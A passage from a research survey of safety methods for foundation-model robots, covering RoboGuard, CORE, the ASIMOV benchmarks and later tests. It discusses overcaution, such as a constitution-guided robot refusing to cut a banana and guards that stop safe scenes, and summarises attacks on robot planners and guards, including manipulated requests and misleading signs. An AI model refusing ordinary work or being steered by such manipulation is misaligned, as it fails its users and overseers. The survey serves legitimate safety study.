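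Second, a conventional program compares the formulas with the plan from the robot's own language model. They conflict because the plan includes the storeroom, so the program looks for a plan that satisfies all the safety formulas and departs as little as possible from the user's request. Here, the robot would skip the storeroom and take another route to the dock. After someone cleans up the spill and the map changes, the same general rule no longer produces a formula about the storeroom, so the original plan can run.

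The RoboGuard team reported that, in tests with deliberately manipulated requests in simulation and on a physical robot, the share of unsafe plans carried out fell from 92% to below 2.5%, with no loss of performance on safe plans. The reduction is large, but the baseline was an unprotected planner facing requests designed to defeat it, so the 92% is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would get an unsafe plan.

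The guarantee covers only the second step. If the formulas are right, the repaired plan satisfies them. If the trusted model leaves out a rule, or the map doesn't show the spill, the program can't correct the plan for it. RoboGuard also needs an extra language model query to write the formulas, and it checks the sequence of steps in a plan but not the movements within each step.

*Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely*, a later paper about a voice-controlled exoskeleton arm, treats RoboGuard's four design criteria as a reference for subsequent work. The criteria are that a guardrail should leave safe behaviour alone, use few resources, adapt its rules to the context and withstand attacks.

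### From camera images to places the robot may not go

RoboGuard needs a map from a person or another system. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement for mobile robots in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*. Their system, CORE, starts with an instruction as general as "follow pedestrian social norms" and works out the specific limits from camera images.

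A vision-language model describes safe and unsafe regions in each image using four relations: on, near, around and between. For a wet floor sign, it might give "on the floor" as safe and "around the sign" as unsafe. For a row of traffic cones, "between the cones" would be unsafe even where the gaps are wide enough for the robot. A segmentation model finds the pixels for each phrase, and the depth camera places them on a floor grid with cells 20 centimetres wide. The system counts how often the robot has observed each cell as safe or unsafe. A cell with six safe observations and two unsafe ones scores 0.75, which is above the 0.5 threshold, so it counts as safe.

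A safety filter called a control barrier function then enforces the limits. Let *h* be the robot's distance from the edge of the safe region, positive inside it. The filter chooses the velocity closest to what the planner asked for, subject to

rate of change of *h* ≥ −0.25 × *h*

A robot heading straight for the edge may therefore move at no more than 0.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, 0.25 at 1 metre and 0.05 at 20 centimetres. It slows down as it approaches and, in theory, never crosses. The filter requires no information about how the planner works.

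Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area, running 12 tasks five times each. In half of the tasks, the planner's goal led the robot into a region it should have avoided, such as one behind a row of cones. They then ran six tasks five times each on a physical Boston Dynamics Spot robot. An unsafe task counted as a success if the filter prevented the violation, and a safe task counted as a success if the filter let the robot finish.

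| Setting and method | Safe tasks | Unsafe tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, correct rules supplied in advance | 100% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Simulation, CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation, rules guessed before deployment | 93.3% | 16.6% | 55.0% |
| Simulation, obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Spot robot, CORE | 86.6% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Spot robot, obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

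Obstacle avoidance scored zero because the team chose hazards that weren't physical obstacles. The comparison with rules that a language model guessed before seeing the environment is more informative. Those rules worked for prominent hazard signs and little else, so most of the gain came from looking at the scene. On the Spot robot, most failures came from putting the unsafe region in the wrong place.

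The main drawback is that the vision-language model, Gemma 3 27B, is slow. It took 4.1 seconds per image, and a robot moving at half a metre per second covers about 2 metres in that time. In some simulated failures, the model recognised the hazard too late. A smaller version took 2.2 seconds but correctly identified only 67% of unsafe regions, compared with 85% for the larger one. Removing the written reasoning from the larger model's output cut its time to 2.8 seconds but lowered its accuracy on safe regions from 91% to 61%.

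The team also derived a guarantee that at least 90% of journeys will stay out of unsafe regions. It depends on an estimate of how likely the model is to detect a hazard at a given distance, and on the model detecting the hazard before the robot enters it. The 93% success rate on unsafe tasks in simulation is consistent with the guarantee. The robot succeeded in 13 of 15 unsafe trials, just short of 90%, but 15 trials are too few for the shortfall to mean much.

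CORE decides where a robot may drive. It cannot represent the difference between pouring water into a mug and pouring it onto a hand, so the problem Pappas and Barez describe remains unsolved for robots with arms.

### Training the model instead

The main alternative is to make the robot's own model safe. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026), an ICML position paper, describes this view and rejects it. RLHF has already brought language models much closer to what users intend, developers have trained models on written principles, and some researchers want safety to be an objective from the first stage of training. If refusal training doesn't cover physical hazards, developers can add them. Google DeepMind has done so for the questions in its ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, and other researchers have trained VLAs while limiting a measured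 safety cost.

Training has advantages over an external check. It adds no delay when the robot acts, and Li and colleagues warn that when milliseconds matter, a slow safeguard can make a correct decision useless. Training can also cover situations that nobody has written a rule for. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) presents a safety layer that engineers can attach to the end of existing robot models, with only small effects on task performance. But an expert has to write the constraints for each task and robot, which the paper describes as demanding work.

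The position paper replies that training puts no barrier between a model's decision and the motors. If a well-trained model misjudges a hazard unlike those in its training, nothing stops the movement. Gulati and Raval's results add a practical reason for a separate check, since a developer can fine-tune the robot's model for a new task without changing the guard.

The case for an external guard is stronger at present, because RoboGuard and CORE have both worked on physical robots. However, neither team compared its guard with a planner trained on the same physical hazards, so their results don't show that training would do worse. The guards also depend on training. CORE's larger model identified many more unsafe regions than its smaller one, and better safety training would presumably improve it further. If the planner and the guard use similar models trained on similar data, they may overlook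 the same hazards, which would make the guard much less useful.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) proposes applying the robotics approach to chatbots. It points out that roboticists rarely assume a learned controller will always behave correctly, so they build layers that intervene before the system reaches an unsafe state. Its claim that safety training offers "no protection" against manipulation or unfamiliar situations is too strong, since trained models do refuse many harmful requests. But the paper is right that chatbot products already combine filters, planners and language models without a general theory of what the combination guarantees when each part is only partly reliable. Because this is still a proposal, it does not yet count as a method that alignment researchers have taken from robotics.

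## March 2025: semantic safety, the ASIMOV benchmark and constitutions written from data

Developers of robot planners and guardrails mostly tested them on hazards they had picked themselves, often in a handful of scenes. Comparing robot models requires a large common set of situations. In March 2025, Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Princeton University released one, the ASIMOV benchmark. They also described how a model, rather than an engineer, could write a robot's constitution from the same kind of data.

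### Harm that depends on what things are

Semantic safety means avoiding harms that depend on what things are and on the situation. For example, a soft toy that a robot puts on a stove may catch fire if the stove is on, but is merely in the wrong place if the stove is off. The arm's path, force and distance from people are the same in both cases, so a collision-avoidance controller allows both movements.

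An engineer could fix this case by adding a variable for whether the stove is on, but other cases need other variables. A bowl of peanuts is dangerous if a guest is allergic, and cleaning fluid is dangerous if it is in a lemonade bottle. Reachability analysis needs a definition of the unsafe states, and nobody can list every dangerous combination of objects, places and people in a home. A language model's training text at least describes many of them.

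Semantic safety doesn't replace collision avoidance. A robot that correctly declines to put a toy on a stove could still hit a child while reaching for a shelf.

Sermanet and colleagues argue that semantic safety became urgent once engineers gave vision-language models control of robots that can touch things. These models understand scenes well enough to be useful, but they also make things up, and users can manipulate them into breaking their rules.

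Researchers had dealt with hazards of this kind before 2025, including KnowNo's metal bowl and the sharp objects in AutoRT's constitution. Both projects used the hazards to test a planner. AutoRT's hardest test of its rules used five scenes. ASIMOV measured semantic safety itself, on a much larger scale.

### From a kitchen photograph to a labelled question

The benchmark has three kinds of material. The first is photographs of real household scenes that an image generator has edited to add a hazard. The second comes from hospital injury reports, and the third consists of situations in which considerations conflict.

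An invented item of the first kind might start from an ordinary photograph of a kitchen with a stove and an empty worktop. A model suggests something that would make the scene risky, such as a lit burner with a soft toy beside it, and an image generator adds both. A language model then writes instructions that somebody might give a robot in this kitchen, such as "put the toy on the burner" and "put the toy on the shelf". Each instruction becomes a question about whether the robot should do it, and here the right answers are no and yes. If people have labelled the item, the model being tested scores a point when its answer matches their judgment.

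An ASIMOV image question has an advantage over the text descriptions given to AutoRT's language model, because the model being tested has to detect the burner in the edited photograph.

Injury reports provide real hazards without relying on a model to generate them. For example, a report might record that a small child swallowed a button battery from a coffee table. Working backwards from the injury gives a situation in which a child is in a room with a loose battery. It also gives an instruction that a robot should refuse even though it contains no alarming word, such as "leave the battery on the coffee table".

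Hospital reports cover only injuries bad enough for someone to seek treatment, so they omit near misses, ruined laptops and injured pets. They also record accidents among people, and a robot might cause accidents in ways people rarely do, such as by carrying a full pan across a room without reacting to a shout.

Dilemmas are harder to label. For example, a man with dementia might ask a robot to unlock the front door at night. Unlocking it would respect his wishes but may put him in danger, and sensible people could disagree about what the robot should do. A single right answer to such an item reflects the view of most labellers, or of just one.

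The generation process is easy to scale. Sermanet and colleagues report that the benchmark has 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions (more exactly, about 2.9 million), or about six instructions per situation. The validation set has 2,273 instructions, and people labeled 1,140 of them. That is about one in 2,500 of all the instructions in the benchmark.

A test of 1,140 questions is still large for this field. If a model gets 84% of them right, the sampling error is about two percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because several instructions can share a situation, and a model that misreads the picture may get them all wrong.

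### Questions and answers from the same model family

The models that wrote the questions and the models that answered them belong to the same family, which affects what the scores mean.

The most serious problem is that the generator and the model under test may have the same blind spots. If no model in the family has learned that a certain houseplant is poisonous to cats, the generator won't write a question about that hazard, so the model under test will never face one. The human labellers can't fix this, because they only correct the answers to existing questions. A high score therefore shows that a model recognises hazards that related models could produce questions about. The injury reports partly address this, because the accidents happened whether or not a model could have predicted them.

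A second possible problem is the wording. A model writing a bad instruction may use phrases that reveal the instruction is bad, and a related model may be especially good at detecting them. Wang and colleagues found such clues in another benchmark of household tasks. Researchers could check for them in ASIMOV by giving its instructions, without the pictures, to a program that only counts words.

The resemblance matters less when comparing constitutions, because all of them are tested on the same questions. But some of the generated constitutions were written from images, as were many of the questions. Rules written from edited images of kitchens have an advantage on questions about such images over rules taken from a 1942 short story. A fairer comparison would use hazards from a source that was not used to write any of the rules.

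### Generating and merging rules

Constitutional AI and AutoRT both used rules written by hand. If rules are written from data, researchers can at least trace each one to the situation it came from.

For each undesirable situation, the model writes a rule that would have prevented it. For the toy on the burner, the rule might be "do not place flammable objects on a hot surface". For a tea towel draped over a toaster, it might be "keep cloth away from appliances that produce heat". Thousands of scenes produce thousands of rules, many of them nearly the same.

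Merging could combine the two rules above into "keep anything that can burn away from sources of heat". This version is shorter and also covers a newspaper on a radiator, which neither scene contained. Taken literally, though, it would stop the robot from putting a log on the fire or a wooden spoon in a hot pan. Enough merging produces something like "avoid causing harm", which names no specific action to avoid and leaves the model to decide what is harmful.

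Sermanet and colleagues studied this trade-off between generality and specificity by building constitutions of many lengths. They generated some from images, had a model generate others from its recall of science fiction, and included rules written by people.

### Amending Asimov's First Law

The third step, which the team calls auto-amending, is meant to add nuance to a blunt rule. The model looks for a counterfactual, a hypothetical situation in which following the rule as written would be wrong, and rewrites the rule to give the right result there. This cycle can repeat.

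Under Asimov's First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The amendments below are invented examples of how the procedure works.

Suppose a nurse asks the robot to prick a patient's finger for a blood test. The law forbids this because a pricked finger is an injury, but most people would want the robot to do it. The model adds an exception for minor injuries that are part of medical care and that the patient has agreed to. The next counterfactual is a patient who agreed in the morning and now pulls her hand away. The exception as written still permits the test, so the model changes "has agreed to" to "agrees to at that moment".

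The second half of the law, which forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction, causes a different problem. If a man smokes on his balcony, the robot has to take his cigarette away, because smoking harms him. The model adds an exception for adults who knowingly choose a risk to themselves.

After three rounds the law is longer and gives better answers in all three situations, but it can give worse answers in others. Suppose an adult tells the robot to mix bleach with another cleaner because the bath is very dirty. The original law forbids this because the fumes could injure him. Under the amended law, a model might decide that he has knowingly chosen the risk. The amendment doesn't cover fumes spreading to the next room, or a man who doesn't know the mixture is poisonous. Each exception depends on a judgment, here about what he knows, and a robot will sometimes judge wrongly.

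So amending a rule can raise or lower its performance, depending on how often the test contains cases that need the exception and how often a model applies the exception where it doesn't belong. Sermanet and colleagues claim only that the process "can lead to increased alignment with human preferences", and it lowered the score for the Three Laws.

### What the 84.3% measures

The team's main result is a top "alignment rate" of 84.3% with generated constitutions. The rate measures how often a model's verdict on an instruction agrees with the benchmark's label, which is a narrower sense of "alignment" than the one used in AI alignment research. A robot that matched every label could still pursue something its owner doesn't want in a situation the benchmark doesn't cover, or approve a safe instruction and carry it out dangerously.

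The 84.3% is an average of two modes, a normal one and an adversary mode that represents a model under hostile influence. The best-ranked constitution scored 87.7% in the normal mode. If the 84.3% is a simple average, the same constitution scored about 80.9% in the adversary mode, and the model's error rate rose by more than half, from 12.3% to 19.1%. The adversary-mode score is more relevant for a robot that strangers can talk to.

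Without a constitution, the model scored 83.6% in the normal mode. The best constitution removed about a quarter of the errors, a useful but modest gain, because the model already had most of the ability to tell good instructions from bad ones. Rules made a much bigger difference in AutoRT, but AutoRT used an earlier model, and its check also covered whether a one-armed robot could do the task, which a model can't work out from common sense.

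The gain of 4.1 points is hard to interpret, partly because the team asked the model a different question when it had no constitution. With a constitution, the question was whether an instruction broke the rules, which can't be asked when there are no rules. Language models are sensitive to wording, so some of the 4.1 points may come from the change of question rather than from the rules. The team could separate the two effects by giving the model a constitution with one empty rule, such as "behave well", and asking the same question as with the other constitutions.

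The 87.7% is also the highest score among many constitutions, and the top scorer in such a comparison has usually been a little lucky as well as good. The 4.1-point margin is about 47 of the 1,140 answers, more than luck in the choice of questions would normally produce for a single constitution picked in advance. The margin is less secure for the best of many, and a second set of questions would show whether it holds.

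Asimov's Three Laws averaged 75.1% over the two modes, 9.2 points below the best generated constitution. This may be because the laws are about injury to people, obedience and the robot's own survival. Putting a metal bowl in a microwave in an empty house injures nobody directly, and the Second Law requires a robot to obey orders that don't conflict with the First. A model that follows the laws would therefore approve some instructions that it would reject without them. Rules can make a model worse, and a developer who writes a short list without testing it may not notice.

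The alignment rate also combines two mistakes with very different consequences in a home: accepting a bad instruction and refusing a good one. Suppose half of the questions describe something the robot shouldn't do. One model could score 87.7% by rejecting 95% of the bad instructions and accepting 80.4% of the good ones. Another could get the same score by rejecting 80.4% of the bad ones and accepting 95% of the good ones. In a home where 50 of 1,000 instructions are bad, the first model would accept two or three of them and refuse about 186 reasonable requests. The second would accept about ten bad instructions and refuse about 48 reasonable requests. An owner would probably switch off the first robot because it refused so often, while a safety regulator would worry about the bad instructions the second accepted.

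### Rules too long to read

Sermanet and colleagues defend written constitutions mainly because people can read and change them. They do not recommend a universal constitution, since laws, cultures and institutions differ, and they say the ones they generated are for research, not deployment. A hospital in Japan and a family in Brazil could each start from a generated constitution and edit it.

Their best constitution makes this hard because it is about 298,000 characters long, or around 50,000 words. Reading it once would take about three and a half hours at a normal speed. It is roughly twice as long as Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude.

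Checking the document for contradictions would be harder than reading it. If an average rule takes 150 characters, the document holds about 2,000 rules, which make about 2 million pairs that might contradict each other. Someone who wants the robot to handle kitchen knives would have to find every rule that involves blades, cutting, children, pointing or carrying. People can still inspect individual rules, which they can't do with a model's weights. But nobody could predict what the robot will do from reading the whole document.

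A program could get round this by retrieving only the rules relevant to the current scene, which the owner could then edit. A shorter, slightly less accurate constitution might also be better for anyone who has to answer for the robot's behaviour. Longer constitutions also use more computing resources, because the model has to process the whole text, or reuse a stored version of that processing, whenever it judges an instruction.

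### Seven driving cases and a banana

Driving is an obvious place to try out written rules with exceptions, because legislators have been writing them for a century. Nearly every traffic rule has a case in which a sensible driver breaks it, such as crossing a solid line to get around a fallen tree. The team's driving check covered only seven cases. One different answer changes the result by 14 percentage points, so the check can illustrate the method but can't show how reliable it is.

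Sermanet and colleagues also report that a robot with a constitution was able to "effectively reject unconstitutional actions". The system refused to cut a banana, for example, which shows that written rules can stop a task before the robot moves. The decision is debatable. Cutting fruit is ordinary kitchen work, and a household robot that won't do it is less useful. But a cautious owner might well keep a new robot away from knives, and AutoRT's rule about sharp objects would have produced the same refusal. The example is a good argument for letting people edit the rules, since an owner who disagreed could, in principle, find the responsible rule and change it.

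A refusal of this kind is also the easiest part of semantic safety, because the instruction names the risky act and the system has time to consider it before moving. But a robot that has already agreed to slice the banana must notice when a child's hand reaches for a piece. Later versions of ASIMOV test whether models notice danger as it develops.

### What came from alignment research

Sermanet and colleagues say they use "Constitutional AI mechanisms". They took one part of the method, using a model to judge a proposal against written principles, which AutoRT had already applied to robots. The new paper tested this on far more situations than AutoRT and showed that the choice of rules matters, since the Three Laws did much worse than the best generated list.

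The ASIMOV work kept the constitution in the prompt, so robotics researchers still had not adopted the part of Constitutional AI that trains a model on its constitution. A constitution in the prompt is easy to swap for another, which a study of many constitutions needs. However, the results are weak evidence of how a robot would behave if its developer trained it on the same rules.

Alignment researchers also use models to write test questions, but their typical question is a piece of text that should or should not get an answer. ASIMOV's questions are about scenes, and the same instruction can be fine in one scene and harmful in another. This dependence on the scene comes from robotics, as does the decision to start with photographs of real rooms.

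Within robotics, the new parts are writing rules from images, merging those rules at different lengths, and amending them with counterfactuals, which the team describes as novel. The amendment step is not specific to robots. A chatbot developer could use it to find a case where a principle about medical advice gives the wrong answer, then rewrite the principle to fit. The disappointing result for the Three Laws would be a reason to measure the effect of each amendment before keeping it.

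The injury reports have no close counterpart in Constitutional AI. Hospitals have recorded how people get hurt at home, in far more cases than any group of developers could recall. When a rule starts from such a report, people outside the company can check the reason for it.

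## September 2025 to July 2026: testing whether models notice danger and stop

The first ASIMOV benchmark measured whether a model could judge an instruction before a robot acted on it. Once a robot is moving, it may have only a second or two to notice a new danger and stop. From September 2025, researchers published tests of this ability that used short videos, simulated homes and simulations of the robots' own movements.

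### ASIMOV-2.0

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues presented ASIMOV-2.0 in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). Four of the eight researchers, all at Google DeepMind, had built the first version. They again started from injury reports, this time from a US system that collects about 500,000 a year from the emergency departments of some 100 hospitals. In one report, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

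A language model turned each report into a short scenario and added something a robot or assistant could do, such as telling the grandmother what the child had in his mouth. A second model criticised the draft, and the first revised it. Five people then answered each question about the scenario, and the team dropped items where the answers differed too much.

The benchmark has 319 of these text scenarios, 287 videos and 164 still images. The videos, made with Google's video generator Veo 3, last 5 to 10 seconds and are meant to pass from a safe situation to an unsafe one. People judged that 94 of them showed a realistic injury and that the other 193 did not, although some of those looked alarming. Each image comes with a limit on the robot's body or task, modelled on industrial standards such as ISO 10218. For example, the robot may lift up to 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with two. The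 model has to point at the objects that the robot may handle, and it breaks the limit if any point lands inside a box that people drew around a forbidden object.

Jindal and colleagues tested the GPT, Claude and Gemini models of September 2025.

| Task | Medium | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | Text | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | Text | 74% correct for the top models |
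| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | Text | 66% correct for the top models |
| Recognise the risk | Video | Below the text score by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, with a smaller drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Give the last moment to intervene | Video | Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.75 seconds off on average |
| Point only at permitted objects | Images | Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

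Models scored lower when they had to see a danger and choose an action than when the test described the danger in words. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, mostly did worse than large ones. GPT-5-mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the injury.

The 74% score may hide a failure to recognise harmful actions, which matters for robots. Only 41 of 319 proposed actions increased the risk of injury, so a model that never recognised a harmful action could still score up to 87%. Gemini's advantage on video is also hard to interpret, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the scenarios and another Google model generated the clips.

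Questions about grippers produced the most errors, accounting for 26% of Claude Opus 4.1's violations and 20% of GPT-5's. Jindal and colleagues suggest from this that models know too little about robot hardware. But these questions also make up 23% of the test, so the models did about as badly on the other questions.

### Marking the last moment to intervene

For the videos, the team asked five people for the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. It kept only clips where the standard deviation of their answers was below one second. The team compares the model's answer to the same question with the average human answer.

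Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a model watching a clip of a child near an electrical outlet. The model identifies the risk of electric shock and gives 3.5 seconds as the last moment to intervene. If the five people also averaged 3.5, an answer of 3.1 would count as proactive and one of 3.9 as reactive, but both would be hits because they are within half a second of the average. A robot that acted at 3.9 seconds would be too late. Gemini 2.5 Pro got a hit on 56% of the clips. Jindal and colleagues also compared early and late answers, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to answer earlier than GPT-5.

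The human answers are imprecise too. If five people's answers have a standard deviation of one second, the most the team allowed, their average has a standard error of about 0.45 seconds. A model that always gave the true moment would then be within half a second of that average only about 74% of the time. Some of the 44% of misses may therefore come from errors in the human answers rather than the model's.

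The task is also easier than a robot's job in two ways. The question presupposes an injury, while most of the time nothing is about to go wrong around a robot. The model also has the whole clip, including the end, while a robot has only the footage so far.

### Training a model to reason about the robot's limits

Models broke fewer limits when they had more computing time to reason before answering, and small models gained the most. Jindal and colleagues then trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the planner in Google DeepMind's robot system, to reason better. They used 200 new examples, each pairing a picture with a limit, made in the same way as the test items.

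The reasoning in each training example followed a fixed format that listed every object in the picture, marked each one as permitted or forbidden under the limit, and then gave the points for the permitted ones. The team fine-tuned the model on these examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model lost reward if any point fell on a forbidden object.

In one of the paper's examples, the gripper was not allowed to touch anything hot from friction, and the picture contained a climbing rope that was smoking and glowing. The untrained model identified the hot rope but then pointed at it, because it had misread the request as asking for the forbidden objects. The trained model listed seven objects, excluded two pieces of rope and pointed at the other five. At least some of the violations in the test therefore happened because the model misunderstood the question,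 even though it had noticed the hazard.

After training, the model broke the limits less often than any of the major models in the comparison, and its reasoning was half as long. A model that pointed at nothing would also never break a limit, so this measure cannot show whether training reduced the model's ability to point. The team checked for that with a separate pointing test. The average score fell, though not by a statistically significant amount, and all four reported sub-scores fell by 1.6 to 2.9 points.

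OpenAI researchers had described a similar procedure for chat models, called deliberative alignment, in December 2024. They fine-tuned a model on examples in which it reasons about a written safety policy before answering, then used reinforcement learning, with another model grading the answers against the policy. The trained chat model no longer needs the policy in its prompt, but the robot model still gets its limits in the system instructions. The robotics team could also replace the grading model with a simple check of whether a point lies inside a box.

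Jindal and colleagues trained a robot planner to reason about written rules and measured the effect. This counts as a shared method by the definition used here, although they don't credit OpenAI's work as the source of their procedure. They cite it for its finding that reasoning made models both harder to manipulate and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Their work also goes beyond the robot constitutions of 2024 and early 2025, which nobody had used in training. So far, the planner has been tested on pointing at still pictures, but not on moving an arm.

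### Safety steps in the right order

*IS-Bench*, a 2026 conference paper by Lu, Chen and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory and several Chinese universities, presents a benchmark that checks whether a robot does the steps of a task in a safe order. For example, a robot told to put an apple on a plate may discover that the plate is dirty only after it opens the cabinet. If it puts the apple on the plate and then wipes the plate, the final scene looks fine, but the apple has touched the dirt.

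IS-Bench runs household tasks from an existing collection in a physics simulator. Its 161 scenarios contain 388 risks, such as an oil bottle on top of the stove. Each risk has a safety condition and a trigger. If the trigger is placing an apple on a plate, a program checks just before that step that the plate has no stains. If the trigger is turning on a stove, the program checks that a later step turns it off. About a quarter of the conditions have to be met before a risky step and the rest after one. The Safety Chip's monitor enforced the same kind of rule about order, but a person supplied its rules, whereas the models in IS-Bench usually had to work them out.

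At each step, the model gets pictures from five cameras, a list of objects and its own past actions, and chooses one of 18 skills. Lu and colleagues tested 16 models with three kinds of prompt, which either gave a general reminder to consider hazards, told the model to identify the hazards before planning, or listed the safety conditions. Each cell of the table gives the share of tasks completed, then the share completed safely.

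| Model | General reminder | Told to identify hazards first | Given the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% / 33.8% | 53.8% / 33.8% | 76.3% / 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% / 42.5% | 75.0% / 52.5% | 66.2% / 58.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% / 38.8% | 56.3% / 33.8% | 83.8% / 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5% / 27.3% | 49.1% / 29.8% | 57.1% / 45.3% |

With a general reminder, the best models completed about four tasks in five, but fewer than half of them safely. (The paper's text gives the safe share as below 40%, but its results show 42.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.) Most failures involved precautions needed before a risky step. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 90.5% of the conditions that applied after a step and 30.3% of those that applied before one. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can work out from its list of past actions that it should turn the stove off, but has to look at the room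 to notice the oil bottle.

Telling models to first identify hazards raised the share of conditions met by 9.3% on average, but lowered the share of tasks completed by 9.4%. GPT-4o safely completed as many tasks as before, but failed at many that it had previously completed unsafely.

When the prompt listed the conditions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro met over 90% of them. This supports the paper's conclusion that the models can deal with hazards they know about and fail mainly because they don't notice them. Drawing boxes around the objects in the pictures also helped models name the hazards, but having them write their own captions did not.

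The benchmark depends heavily on GPT-4o, which extracted the safety principles, looked for hazards in the tasks and wrote the conditions, although people checked that each task had a safe solution. Its simulated homes contain no people who move about and cause new hazards. All 16 models are now well behind the state of the art, so a current planner would probably score higher.

### Pairs of scenes that differ in one cue

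*EgoSafetyBench* (Panpatil, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models as guards that watch video from a robot's point of view and decide when to intervene. It has 1,200 video scenarios, with a label for every half second, and is designed to expose guards that catch every hazard by stopping the robot at every opportunity.

The scenarios come in sets that are nearly identical except for one visible cue that decides whether the scene is dangerous. An invented example would be a toddler beside a pan on a stove, with the burner lit in one clip and off in the other. A guard that raised the alarm in 90% of clips, regardless of content, would catch 90% of the hazards but get both clips right in only about nine of 100 such pairs.

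Eight hundred of the scenarios are routine, suspicious but safe, obviously hazardous, or hazardous only because of the context. Across ten models, Panpatil and colleagues found that the guards often recognised that a video contained a hazard but missed the hazardous moments themselves, especially when the danger depended on context. Scoring only whole videos would hide this. For example, a robot that raised the alarm four seconds before a child reached for a pan, but was silent when she did, would be marked correct even though it failed to protect her.

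The other 400 scenarios contain text within the scene, such as a sign that misdescribes it, along with matched versions in which the text is true. Misleading signs made every model worse, and the most vulnerable ones missed up to a third of the hazards. Some others kept their detection rate, but the matched versions showed that they did so by raising the alarm indiscriminately, intervening on safe scenes as well.

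Most of the videos are synthetic, so the team also tested the models on 20 clips of real video. The models ranked in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87 for missed hazards and 0.94 for detecting misleading text (1 would be the same order). This suggests that the better guards stay better on real video, but 20 clips are too few for a good estimate of how many hazards a guard would miss in a real home.

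### Testing a robot's movements inside a video model

ASIMOV-2.0 and EgoSafetyBench test models as observers, but a VLA also moves things, and some dangers arise only from how it moves. Testing for these dangers on a real robot is risky. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) mentions a team that halted such tests after a general-purpose model's unsafe actions damaged the hardware. Physics simulators avoid this risk, but someone has to build every object in them.

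Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used a video generator as the simulator. They fine-tuned Google's Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict what the robot's four cameras would show, given their current images and the robot's next positions. The VLA uses the predicted images to choose its next movements, and the video model predicts again, for eight seconds in all. An image editor can add a new object to the starting picture from a text description.

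They compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics VLA on five tasks for a two-armed robot, and checked the video model's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. They mainly wanted to know whether the video model ranked the versions correctly, which they measured with the mean maximum rank violation. For each version *i*, this metric takes the largest gap in real success rates, |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ|, between *i* and any version *j* that the video model ranked in the wrong order relative to *i*. It then averages these gaps over all the versions. For example, if there were only two versions, with real success rates of 60% and 50%, and the video model reversed them, the score would be 0.10. A score of 0 means that the video model ranked all the versions correctly.

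The video model ranked the versions accurately on familiar tasks, though its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. It also predicted which changes would hurt the strongest version most. Unfamiliar objects to pick up hurt performance most, followed by new backgrounds, and stray soft toys on the table hurt it least. For these predictions, the rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation with real success rates was 0.86. The videos also showed why unfamiliar objects caused failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot went for a banana, which was familiar to it.

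To test safety, the team had a model generate scenes whose hazard is apparent only from the picture and the instruction together. In one, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was near the block, and the robot touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it, which could break the screen. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things.

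The 1,600 trials therefore support the predictions about success but not those about safety. For safety, the paper gives examples but doesn't report how many scenes the team generated, how many ended badly, or how often a predicted accident failed to happen on the real robot. The method can find dangerous behaviour that developers would otherwise miss, but it can't yet estimate how common that behaviour is. The video model also sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere, and it is poor at simulating contact between the robot and small objects, which is a serious weakness because most injuries involve contact.

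Tests outside Google found related problems. In an experiment in *OGAM* (2026), OpenVLA received 87 automatically generated instructions. Of these, 24 were feasible, and the model completed none of them. In 43 of the 87 episodes, it did or tried to do a task from its training instead. Thirteen episodes produced hazards that nobody had asked for. When told to "put the rack in the stove", for example, the model turned the stove on and left it on. These hazards came from incompetence, so training the model to refuse harmful requests would not have prevented them.

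Robot models that usually complete their tasks can still behave unsafely. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites SafeVLA-Bench, which checks simulated robot runs against rules written in temporal logic. Models that succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28% of episodes. In simulated kitchen tasks, 38 to 56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

### Gemini Robotics 2 and ASIMOV-Agentic

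On 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which again pairs a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, with a VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) also announced a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the planner as a supervisor of the VLA. The planner starts movements by issuing tool calls, short commands that another program carries out. The benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

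This system needs to predict failure because its humanoid version picked things up from the floor in only 45.7% of attempts, according to the company's figures. Google DeepMind has not announced a guarantee for ER 2 like the one KnowNo got from conformal prediction.

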